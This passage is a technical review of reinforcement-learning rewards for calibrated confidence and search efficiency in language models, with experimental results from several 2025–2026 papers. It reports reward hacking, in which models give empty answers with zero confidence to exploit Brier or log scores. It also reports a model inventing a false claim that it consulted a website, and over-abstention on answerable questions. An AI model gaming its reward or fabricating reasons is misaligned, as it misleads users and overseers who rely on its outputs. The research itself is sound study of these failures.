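With the Brier score alone, an answer given with an honest confidence of 70% loses 0.09 the seven times in ten it is right and 0.49 the three times it is wrong, an average loss of 0.21. Nonsense given with 0% confidence loses nothing, so a model gets the most reward by never trying. Adding a point for correctness removes this incentive when the confidence term is a single Brier score. With the log score, an honest attempt still earns less than nonsense unless its chance of being right is above about 65%.

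Damani and colleagues produced the exploit in two experiments. In one, they took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier score alone. It then gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration perfect. In the other, a model was given up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. It could also reply "−1", which was always wrong. Trained on correctness plus the log score, it replied "−1" with 0% confidence almost every time. Trained with RLCR, it made real predictions, got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02, so it was more accurate but less well calibrated than the model trained with the log score.

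The exploit didn't appear when Damani and colleagues used the log score to train a model on HotpotQA questions. That model got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. They suspect that whether the exploit appears depends on the data and the size of the model.

### Which rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards prevent the exploit. They consider any reward that gives *f*(*c*) for a right answer stated with confidence *c* and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. Their conditions amount to two requirements.

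The first makes honesty optimal. There must be a function *m*(*c*), never negative, such that *f* rises at the rate *m*(*c*)(1 − *c*) and *g* falls at the rate *m*(*c*)*c*. If the true probability is *p*, raising the stated confidence slightly then changes the expected reward at the rate

*p* × *m*(*c*)(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*) × *m*(*c*)*c* = *m*(*c*)(*p* − *c*)

This is positive when *c* is below *p* and negative when *c* is above *p*, so the expected reward peaks at *c* = *p*. For RLCR, *m* is 2 everywhere. For a correctness-only reward, *m* is 0, which avoids the exploit but gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly.

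The second requirement makes it worthwhile for a model to improve its accuracy. For an honest model, a small improvement in *p* changes the expected reward at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence. This difference is smallest near zero confidence, because *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls. It is therefore enough to check that, as confidence approaches zero, the reward for a right answer is at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. RLCR only just passes, because both rewards are 0 at that point. A doubled Brier penalty fails, because a right answer at 0% gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. The log score also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

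Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with each kind of reward and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The table gives accuracy on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on a version of HotpotQA from which they randomly removed paragraphs, leaving some questions without the evidence needed to answer them.

| Reward | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed: easy / medium / hard (%) | DeepMath: easy / medium / hard (%) |
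|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 |
| RLCR | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Minus the Brier score alone | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. This is expected, because under that reward an attempt scores higher on average than a nonsense answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Some responses said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Because the model gives up on only some questions, its overall accuracy may still rise during training, and a developer could miss the problem.

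On other data, the same unsafe rewards did little harm. With every paragraph present, the model trained on correctness plus log score answered 64.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for the model trained on correctness only. An unsafe reward therefore creates an incentive that a model may or may not learn to act on during training.

The log score becomes safe if its weight is small enough and the model can't state extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues multiplied the score by about 0.19 and kept confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%, and their model stayed as accurate as one trained only on correctness.

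A reward that meets the conditions can still train models poorly. One such reward gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so it punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. On DeepMath it gave accuracies of only 33%, 23% and 29%. On the other datasets it lowered accuracy only slightly, and models trained with it were, as intended, less overconfident than models trained with rewards that punish underconfidence more. RLCR punishes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so a stated confidence 20 points too high lowers the reward as much as one 20 points too low.

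### RLCR as an average of abstention rewards

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives RLCR from rewards for abstaining. The derivation starts with an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. By the earlier arithmetic, the model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*.

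Now let the model write an answer and a confidence *q*, and let a fixed rule decide whether to submit the answer. The rule submits it when *t* is below *q* and abstains when *t* is above *q*. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

- for a right answer: *q* × 1 + ∫ from *q* to 1 of (2*t* − 1) d*t* = *q* + (*q* − *q*²) = 2*q* − *q*²
- for a wrong answer: *q* × (−1) + (*q* − *q*²) = −*q*²

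These are the RLCR rewards. For example, a right answer with a stated confidence of 60% receives 0.6 from the thresholds below 60% and 0.24 from those above it, for a total of 0.84, which equals 1 − 0.4².

Uniform averaging gives every threshold equal weight. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a version of the log score with limits at the extremes. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted sum of exam scores at different thresholds, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller fixed amount for wrong ones.

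The derivation also suggests why a model may learn more easily from a score on its stated confidence than from an abstention reward. Wu and colleagues first tried ERT, the method mentioned earlier that failed to make abstention depend on the threshold in the prompt. ERT grades each response at only one threshold, whereas scoring a stated confidence grades it at every threshold at once. A model that states its confidence also attempts every question, so it keeps producing right answers to learn from and can't end up always abstaining.

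In a related comparison, Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and 0.5 for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31 and its AUROC 0.61, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. Training at a single threshold taught the model little about degrees of confidence, although it had also never been trained to state its confidence as a number.

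### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without its usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards, sampling 32 responses per question. Each response had four parts: reasoning, an answer, an analysis of possible errors in the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question required two specific paragraphs, and the researchers removed one from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

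On HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, the model trained only for correctness had an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, while the RLCR model had 62.1% and 0.03. The correctness-only model stated 85–100% confidence on nearly every question, and its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The RLCR model's AUROC was 0.69. On mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

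Some of RLCR's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA comes from detecting missing evidence. Its AUROC was 0.80 when the test included questions with paragraphs removed, and 0.69 when every question had its evidence. The drop suggests that the model was better at detecting a missing paragraph than at identifying which of its other answers were wrong.

On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the HotpotQA model had an average ECE of 0.21. That is still a large error, though much smaller than the 0.46 of the correctness-only model and the 0.40 of the untrained model. The direction of the error also differed between datasets. On SimpleQA, the model got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.34, most of which must be overconfidence because so few of its answers were right. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30,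 most of which must be underconfidence. Its confidence therefore varied less across datasets than its accuracy did. The correctness-only model had a better ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but only because it is nearly certain of every answer and most of its answers there were correct.

The gains also depend on the model. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

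Damani and colleagues also tested whether the model's stated confidence was consistent across responses. They sampled several responses to the same question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. At most one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. On HotpotQA, the totals for RLCR clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they often went higher, though less so than after correctness-only training. The model could thus state high confidence in contradictory answers across different responses to the same question. A person who knew they were torn between two answers wouldn't be 80% sure of each, so on these datasets the stated confidence doesn't reflect the full range of answers the model might give.

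They also had the model write 16 separate analyses of one finished solution, and the stated confidence usually varied little. It varied noticeably more across 16 complete responses to the same question. This counts against the simplest explanation based on cues in the question, because a rule that used only the question would give the same confidence whichever solution the model had written. RLCR's confidence depends on the solution too, although anyone reading the solution could use the same information.

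### The effect of writing about uncertainty

RLCR changes the reward and also makes the model write about its uncertainty before stating a numerical confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models with and without the written analysis to separate the effects of these changes.

| Training reward | Written analysis at test time | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other datasets | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
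|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR | no | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness only | yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness only | no | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the model trained just for correctness to reflect on its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without writing any analysis of its uncertainty. But the RLCR model had practised writing that analysis throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reward would work without that practice.

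The researchers also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained classifiers, separate networks that read a response and predict whether its answer is right. One set read solutions from the correctness-only model, and the other read RLCR responses that included the analysis but had the confidence removed. The classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR responses, but at 7 billion parameters there was little difference. Apparently the larger classifiers could find the signs of error in the solution itself, and the analysis mainly helped the smaller ones by making those signs explicit.

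A model can give a false explanation for an appropriate level of confidence. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence. It wrote in its analysis that the awarding society's website and other reliable sources had no information on the winner, but it had no access to any website. RLCR would deduct only 0.06 for this response, compared with a full point for the correctness-only model's response, which named another wrong person with 100% confidence. GRPO would therefore reinforce the invented reason along with the appropriately low confidence.

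On mathematics, the analyses tended to be generic. Damani and colleagues tried to improve them by first training the model to imitate 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC on mathematics then rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%. It also raised the ECE on those datasets from 0.18 to 0.21, so part of the apparent improvement in calibration had depended on the formatting error.

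### Rewarding Doubt and RL-ARC

The earlier *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3-8B answer trivia questions and used PPO to train only the tokens that express confidence. Training treats each answer as fixed, so the model can't gain by deliberately answering wrong. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward is a log score, with the confidence clipped at both ends because ln 0 would be negative infinity. This training doesn't improve the answers, whereas RLCR trains accuracy and confidence together.

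Bani-Harouni and colleagues report substantially better calibration, including on tasks outside the training data, and suggest that a general awareness of confidence has emerged. Better calibration alone is weak evidence of such awareness. Before training, the model got 63% of its answers right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35, so it was close to certain about everything. Just learning to state lower confidence would have removed most of this error, and would also help on any new task where the model was overconfident.

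For comparison, they also asked the untrained model the same question repeatedly and used the agreement among its answers as the confidence. This gave an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.59. Answer consistency already separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, so a trained model would need to beat it to show that it had learned something more.

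A more recent method, RL-ARC (Lee and Lee, 2026), builds on RLCR. The model states one confidence in its reasoning, *r*, and another in its answer, *a*. The reward is the RLCR reward for *a*, minus a multiple of (*a* − *r*)² if the answer is right or of *r*² if it is wrong. This is meant to stop the model from being sure of an answer when it doubts the reasoning behind it.

With this change, stating its true confidence no longer guarantees the model the highest average reward. Suppose both multiples are 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model states 50% for the answer and 25% for the reasoning, which is the best value to pair with 50%, its average reward is 0.1875. If it states 40% and 20%, its average reward is 0.20. The reward therefore encourages some underconfidence. This helps on unfamiliar questions if models are usually overconfident there, even if they are no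 better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics, fit this reading. On non-mathematical questions, Lee and Lee measured an ECE of 0.16 for RL-ARC and 0.20 for their own rerun of RLCR, but both had an AUROC of 0.54. With Qwen3-8B, discrimination also improved somewhat, from an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, so the tilt towards caution isn't the whole explanation.

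Their reruns also show that RLCR can lower accuracy, even though its reward gives the model no incentive to answer worse. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 59.5% on mathematics after correctness-only training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC.

### Comparison with separate classifiers

If RLCR teaches a model to monitor itself, the model's stated confidence might contain information that a separate network couldn't get from reading its answers. Damani and colleagues trained such a network, starting from another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to read the question and the correctness-only model's full solution and predict whether the answer was right. They compared it with the linear classifier mentioned earlier, which reads the answering model's final-layer activations.

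The table shows results from training on HotpotQA. For the last row, the researchers started with the correctness-only model and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence, not its answers, much as in *Rewarding Doubt*.

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC / ECE | Other datasets: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 |
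| Linear probe on the answering model | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.38 |
| Confidence-only training | 0.53 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.25 |

On familiar questions, the separate classifier came close to RLCR. On mathematics it did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67 on problems like those in training. These results can be explained without assuming that a model has privileged access to its own internal states. However, the classifier wasn't fully independent of the model it judged, because both started with the same pretrained knowledge. If it detected a doubtful answer, that may have been because it lacked the same fact.

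RLCR's advantage appeared on unfamiliar datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and the classifier's was 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the written reasoning about uncertainty, the need to keep adjusting confidence as the model's accuracy improved during training, and shared representations. Shared representations bear most directly on self-monitoring, because a single network that both answers and rates its confidence could use internal information from producing the answer that a separate classifier doesn't have.

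Their own experiments give this suggestion little support. The linear probe reads the answering model's internal state, yet it transferred worse than the separate classifier. This is a weak test, since useful information could be in other layers or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Confidence-only training is a better test because one network produces both the answer and the confidence, as in RLCR. It transferred no better than the separate classifier, so sharing a network is not enough to produce RLCR's advantage. But this method also did poorly on HotpotQA itself, which suggests that the training worked badly in general, and Damani and colleagues think a correctness-only model may be a poor starting point. Shared representations could still help when a model learns to answer and to judge at the same time.

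There is better evidence that written reasoning is part of the explanation. Without its written analysis, RLCR had an ECE of 0.26 on unfamiliar datasets, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.24. The ablation doesn't include AUROC, so it is unclear whether RLCR would still have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the classifier.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the two methods judged different answers. The classifier read solutions from the correctness-only model, which were short and assertive. When asked about an actor's nationality without the relevant paragraphs, that model answered only that he was American. The RLCR model wrote in its reasoning that the text didn't give his nationality, then guessed French with 40% confidence. The second solution would have given a classifier much more evidence about whether the answer was correct. Damani and colleagues also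 trained classifiers on RLCR's responses, but tested them only on HotpotQA questions, so part of RLCR's advantage on unfamiliar datasets may come from its more revealing solutions.

Lee and Lee found a similar pattern when they trained models on mathematics and compared RLCR with a separately trained confidence estimator. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimator was clearly better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.58, and slightly worse outside mathematics, with 0.51 against 0.54. For Qwen3-8B, it was better on mathematics (0.83 against 0.76) and clearly worse on other questions (0.57 against 0.66). More than one laboratory has now found that a model's own stated confidence has an advantage over a separate estimator on unfamiliar questions, but the size of that advantage varies widely.

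Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and compared its stated confidence with the estimates of the value network, a second network used in PPO. The value network came from a run that rewarded only correctness, so the two judged different sets of answers. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.88. On the unfamiliar questions of SimpleQA, the value network did slightly better, with 0.73 against 0.70. The stated confidence was better calibrated on SimpleQA, with an error of 0.46 against 0.67 on a smoothed version of ECE, but both errors are large for models that got about 3–6% of the answers right.

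Wu and colleagues also tracked the value network's estimates through individual solutions. The estimate rose when a check succeeded and fell when the solution reached a contradiction, but it didn't fall at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. Predicting success this way requires only detecting visible signs of trouble in the text, which an outside reader could also notice. It doesn't require detecting any signal that accompanies the mistake itself.

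## Charging a model for each search

When the reward depends only on success and cost, any self-assessment has to appear in what the model does. In *MASH* (2026), Gul, Cardie and Goyal trained small language models to answer factual questions with the help of a Wikipedia search tool. The reward for a response is

reward = correctness × search penalty

Correctness is 1 or 0. The search penalty, a number between 0 and 1, is 1 when the model answers without searching, and extra searches lower it. A wrong answer gets no reward regardless of how many searches the model made, and the model never learns to say "I don't know".

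### When answering from memory pays

Suppose each search multiplies the reward by 0.5, and one search gives the model an 80% chance of answering a question correctly. Searching then earns an average reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while answering from memory earns an average reward equal to the model's closed-book accuracy on that question. The model should therefore answer from memory when that accuracy is above 0.4 and search when it is below. A second search raises the average reward only if it more than doubles the chance of being right.

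Gul and colleagues prove the general version. A policy's expected reward on a question is a weighted average of its expected rewards with no searches, one search, two searches and so on. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best policy always uses the number of searches with the highest expected reward. It answers from memory if its closed-book accuracy exceeds the highest expected reward it could get by searching.

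This rule compares memory with search and sets no minimum standard of reliability. If a question is so obscure that a search leads to the right answer only 20% of the time, searching earns 0.1. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 15% should then guess, even though it will usually be wrong. To follow the rule, a model has to predict both how useful a search would be and how much it remembers.

### A penalty measured against the group

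In training, the penalty depends on the other responses to the same question, although the proof treats it as fixed. GRPO samples 16 responses to each question, and the program penalises only searches beyond the fewest used by any right answer. If every right answer used at least one search, a single search isn't penalised. In the example above, searching on a question the model can't answer from memory then earns 0.8 instead of 0.4.

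On a question the model sometimes knows, the cost of searching depends on how many of the other responses try to answer from memory. If *k* of them do, and each has probability *p* of being right, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. A search then earns

0.4 + 0.4 × (1 − *p*)^*k*

on average. Answering from memory beats this when *p* is above 0.8 if no other response tries it, above 0.5 if two do, and above about 0.41 if eight do. Searching therefore gets cheaper as the model searches more, and more expensive as it answers from memory more. This feedback may help to explain why several training runs ended with a model that always searched or never did.

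Gul and colleagues compared three penalties. One came from OTC, an earlier method for making search more efficient. Another multiplies the reward by a constant for each extra search, 0.5 on Natural Questions and 0.8 on the other datasets. The strictest gives no reward to a response that searched if any response in the group was correct without searching. The table shows how much of its reward a correct answer keeps under each penalty.

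| Penalty | One search, when none was needed | Two searches, when none was needed | Two searches, when one was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Constant factor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

The strict penalty can favour answering from memory even when the model's memory is poor. In the example where eight other responses rely on memory, the break-even accuracy falls from about 0.41 to about 0.17.

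### Training with random numbers of searches

The main experiments used the base version of Qwen2.5-3B because the chat version had learned to abstain in earlier training. The base model didn't vary its searching enough for reinforcement learning to find a good policy, so Gul and colleagues first trained it to imitate example responses, a step called a warm start. For each dataset, a larger model wrote example responses to 1,000 questions, and a program chose at random whether each response would use zero, one or two searches.

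The warm start was not meant to teach the model what it knew. About 35% of the examples had wrong answers, and the number of searches in them was unrelated to what the small model knew. After this stage, the model searched on 66% of the Natural Questions items that the untrained model had got wrong in all ten test attempts, and on 65% of those the untrained model had got right every time. Any further selectivity came from the reinforcement learning that followed.

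The next table gives accuracy and the average number of searches per question. 2Wiki questions, like those in HotpotQA, usually require combining several facts.

| Training | Natural Questions: accuracy (%) / searches | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) / searches | 2Wiki: accuracy (%) / searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, no search tool | 26.0 / 0 | 26.5 / 0 | 9.2 / 0 |
| Correctness only, free searches | 57.3 / 1.00 | 56.3 / 3.00 | 45.4 / 2.98 |
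| OTC | 58.9 / 1.00 | 44.8 / 0.81 | 39.6 / 1.57 |
| MASH with the OTC penalty | 59.8 / 1.00 | 55.4 / 1.14 | 46.0 / 1.60 |
| MASH with the strict penalty | 56.4 / 0.64 | 53.3 / 1.10 | 46.2 / 1.64 |

On Natural Questions, the model trained with OTC searched exactly once for every question. OTC's penalty for searching is mild, but the best policy would still have answered some questions from memory. The untrained model answered about 11% of the questions correctly from memory in all ten attempts. On those questions, answering from memory should earn more than searching, even if the search never fails, because a correct answer after one search earns only 90% of the reward.

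With the strict penalty, the model answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57% of those right. It searched for the rest and got 56% right. A model trained without a search tool got only 26% right across the whole test, so the questions answered from memory were far from a random sample. The model with the strict penalty was 2.5 points less accurate than OTC but made about a third fewer searches.

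The warm start mattered most on questions that needed several searches. With the same penalty, it raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 44.8% to 55.4%. OTC had learned never to search more than once on that dataset, while the model with a warm start searched at least twice on 35% of the questions. Without a warm start, the strict penalty made the model stop searching entirely on both HotpotQA and 2Wiki.

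Two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, behaved similarly on HotpotQA. Both searched once for every question under OTC. With MASH's strict penalty, they answered some questions from memory, searched once for others and searched more than once for the rest, and their accuracy was two to four points higher.

### Counting a search request as abstention

Gul and colleagues then used the same models to measure abstention. They stopped the model as soon as it requested a search and counted the request as "I don't know". The model still makes the same decision as before, whether to answer or search. On Natural Questions, it answers 36% of the questions and gets 57% of those right, so it answers about 21% of all questions correctly.

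For comparison, Gul and colleagues trained the same base model specifically to abstain. The strongest method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. They sampled ten answers to each training question. If the samples indicated that the model could answer the question, they made the correct answer the preferred response. Otherwise, they preferred an abstention. An imitation method used similar labels.

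| Method | Natural Questions: right, of all / of those answered (%) | Natural Questions: abstained when never right / always right before (%) | HotpotQA: right, of all / of those answered (%) | HotpotQA: abstained when never right / always right before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, strict penalty | 20.9 / 57.4 | 85 / 19 | 17.3 / 59.9 | 91 / 31 |
| DPO | 22.3 / 56.2 | 84 / 13 | 19.9 / 53.1 | 86 / 12 |
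| Imitation | 21.7 / 43.3 | 68 / 20 | 20.7 / 34.2 | 50 / 15 |
| Prompt with five examples | 23.4 / 42.5 | 60 / 16 | 14.7 / 31.5 | 61 / 34 |

MASH came close to DPO on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, MASH was more cautious, declining 31% of the questions the untrained model always answered correctly, compared with 12% for DPO. A model trained with the three-valued abstention reward was declining every question within 25 training steps.

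Gul and colleagues emphasise that MASH needs no labels showing which questions the model can answer from memory, but the reward contains much of the same information. Whenever one of the 16 responses is right without a search, the strict penalty indicates that the question didn't need one. MASH gathers this information during training, while DPO relies on labels made beforehand.

Treating a search as abstention is also a problem because the model may skip the search even when its answer from memory is probably wrong. On 2Wiki, the strict model answered 14% of the questions from memory and got only 32.5% of those right. Skipping the search can be reasonable when searching often fails too and wrong answers carry no extra penalty, but it doesn't suit someone who wants the model to answer only when it is probably right.

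In another experiment, Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the correct answer. Within 50 steps, all the models were asking for help on every question, even with the strict penalty. The best policy would still have been to answer known questions from memory, but always asking was an easy strategy to find and earned a reward on most questions. Apparently, the models had kept trying to answer from memory because the search engine sometimes failed. The same problem could arise when a model learns to delegate to a stronger model, which may be far more reliable than a search engine.

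### Needless searches and suppressed searches

Most training of search agents does not penalize searching. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects tool use in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*. They took questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly early in training with zero, one or two searches, and checked the same questions 220 steps later. The number of searches had risen in all three groups. Some answers were still right but took more searches, while others had become wrong after misleading search results.

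In *SAAS* (2026), Tang, Yang and colleagues found the same drift. When the reward depended only on correctness, the model was searching in almost every response by training step 50. Later, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such training blurs the boundary between what a model can answer from memory and what it has to look up. Their results show that the model's behaviour stopped following that boundary, but not that the model lost the ability to detect it. When searches carry no penalty, a model maximises its reward by searching whenever it might help, so it gains little by answering from memory. The ability to answer without searching can even improve during training. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions a model could answer this way rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

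A simple penalty can make a model search too little. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with OTC, the average number of searches on multi-hop questions fell from 3.16 to 2.06, and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. Accuracy barely changed on single-hop questions, which usually need only one search. When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for each search, accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training then collapsed around step 250.

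Chen and colleagues blame the penalty for rewarding any reduction in searches, useful or not. This seems to be only part of the explanation. In the MASH results, a model that had practised different numbers of searches before training with the same OTC penalty almost matched the accuracy of unrestricted searching on HotpotQA, using 1.14 searches per question instead of 3. The damage seems to depend on whether the model can already search well when the penalty begins. Tang and colleagues' own method is consistent with this, since it penalises searches only after accuracy has stopped improving.

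The method Chen and colleagues propose, AKBE, leaves the correctness reward alone and adds a comparison. For each training question, the current model makes some attempts with the search tool and others without it. The program then chooses an example for the model to imitate:

- If only attempts with the tool succeed, it picks the right answer that used the fewest searches.
- If both kinds succeed, it picks a right answer that used no search.
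- If only attempts without the tool succeed, it again picks one of those, because searching may have misled the model.
- If every attempt fails, it picks nothing.

The model learns from these examples and from ordinary GRPO at the same time. On multi-hop questions, Qwen3-4B reached 46.8% accuracy with 2.60 searches, which was more accurate and took fewer searches than training without the comparison. When Chen and colleagues left out the examples of necessary searching, searches fell to 2.15 and accuracy fell to 43.6%, below that of ordinary training.

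Repeating the comparison throughout training also helped. When the examples all came from one model that had already finished training, accuracy was about a point lower, probably because those examples relied on knowledge that the model being trained hadn't yet acquired.

AKBE counts a question as known if at least one attempt without the tool succeeds. With eight attempts, a question the model gets right one time in ten has a 57% chance of being counted as known. When that happens, the model learns to imitate a lucky guess. Accuracy rose overall, so this did little harm on average, but the method may encourage the model to rely too much on memory for some questions.

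Tang and colleagues use a similar comparison to set the reward. Every search lowers the reward on questions the model can answer without searching, while on questions that need searching, only searches beyond the smallest successful number do. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy across seven datasets was 45.8% with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for a method that rewards only correctness.

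In *MMSearch-R1* (2025), a similar study of questions about images, Wu, Deng and colleagues reduced the reward for right answers that involved a search, and trained the model on a deliberate mixture of questions that did and didn't need one. Removing either the penalty or the mixture raised the share of responses that used a search to nearly 100%.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, object that such a penalty punishes a model for searching when it should. This overstates the effect on incentives. If searching gives an 80% chance of success and keeps 90% of the reward, it earns 0.72 on average, while a guess that is sure to be wrong earns 0. They instead label a question as needing a tool if eight attempts without one all fail, then give the model a bonus when its decision matches the label. This rewards accurate self-assessment directly, so the model no longer has to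 learn its value through the search penalty.

### Search and questions that have no answer

None of the search penalties above rewards a model for recognising that a question can't be answered. The model can't earn a reward on such a question either by answering from memory or by searching. If it has learned to search whenever its memory fails, it may respond to an unanswerable question by searching more.

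Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones asked about unknown facts, rested on false premises or left out necessary context. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. (The paper gives 54.7% for the first figure, but its results for the nine models average 53.6%.)

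Almost two-thirds of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average. For most of these models, the harm is small compared with the gain in accuracy. Models also abstained more often when the search results contained evidence that the question had no answer.

A designer can reward a model for abstaining after a failed search, but *TruthRL*-style abstention becomes harder to train when answering takes several steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When that amount was 0, the model abstained on 1.7% of questions and got 49.3% right. At 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% and got none right, even though answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above 5%.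 Abstaining takes one step, while a right answer may require several good searches, which a model early in training rarely makes. When a group has no right answers, GRPO also cancels out the size of the abstention reward, as in *EchoSpec*.

Prior practice again reduced the problem. After the model had imitated 5,000 search examples, even a reward of 0.2 for declining led it to decline only 24% of questions. The researchers then set the reward separately for each question, based on *s*, an estimate of how often the model had answered it correctly before this training. In their best version, the basic reward for declining was 1 − *s*^0.2, with *s* never below 0.05. This reward was about 0.45 for a question with a 5% success rate and 0.04 for one with 80%, so declining earned more on average than answering when the chance of success was below roughly a quarter. A further adjustment lowered the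 reward when the model declined too often overall.

With this reward, the model declined 19% of questions. Compared with giving no reward for declining, this raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 55.9% to 66.2%, but lowered the share of all questions it got right from 55.2% to 52.9%. The task differs from judging its memory before it searches, because the model has to judge whether its searches have succeeded and can partly do so by reading the results.

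### What the decision to search reveals

A model may use a tool even when it can tell that it doesn't need one. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools each task required, and separately let them carry out the tasks with tools available. Some tasks, such as translation and summarising, required no tools.

GPT-5.5 correctly judged that it needed no tool on 68% of those tasks, but refrained from using one on only 33%. On 45% of the tasks, it judged correctly and called a tool anyway. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, judging correctly on 24% and refraining on 46%. Models also failed to use tools they needed. On tasks that required outside information, GPT-4o identified the necessary tools almost perfectly, but the tools it called matched the requirements only 84% of the time.

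Li and colleagues describe some of the overuse as pattern-driven, meaning that models call tools simply because they are available. Their labels come from a general list of what language models can't do, rather than from each model's own successes and failures, so the test measures whether models recognise types of task. It still shows that a search request is an imperfect guide to a model's judgement, at least when searching carries no penalty.

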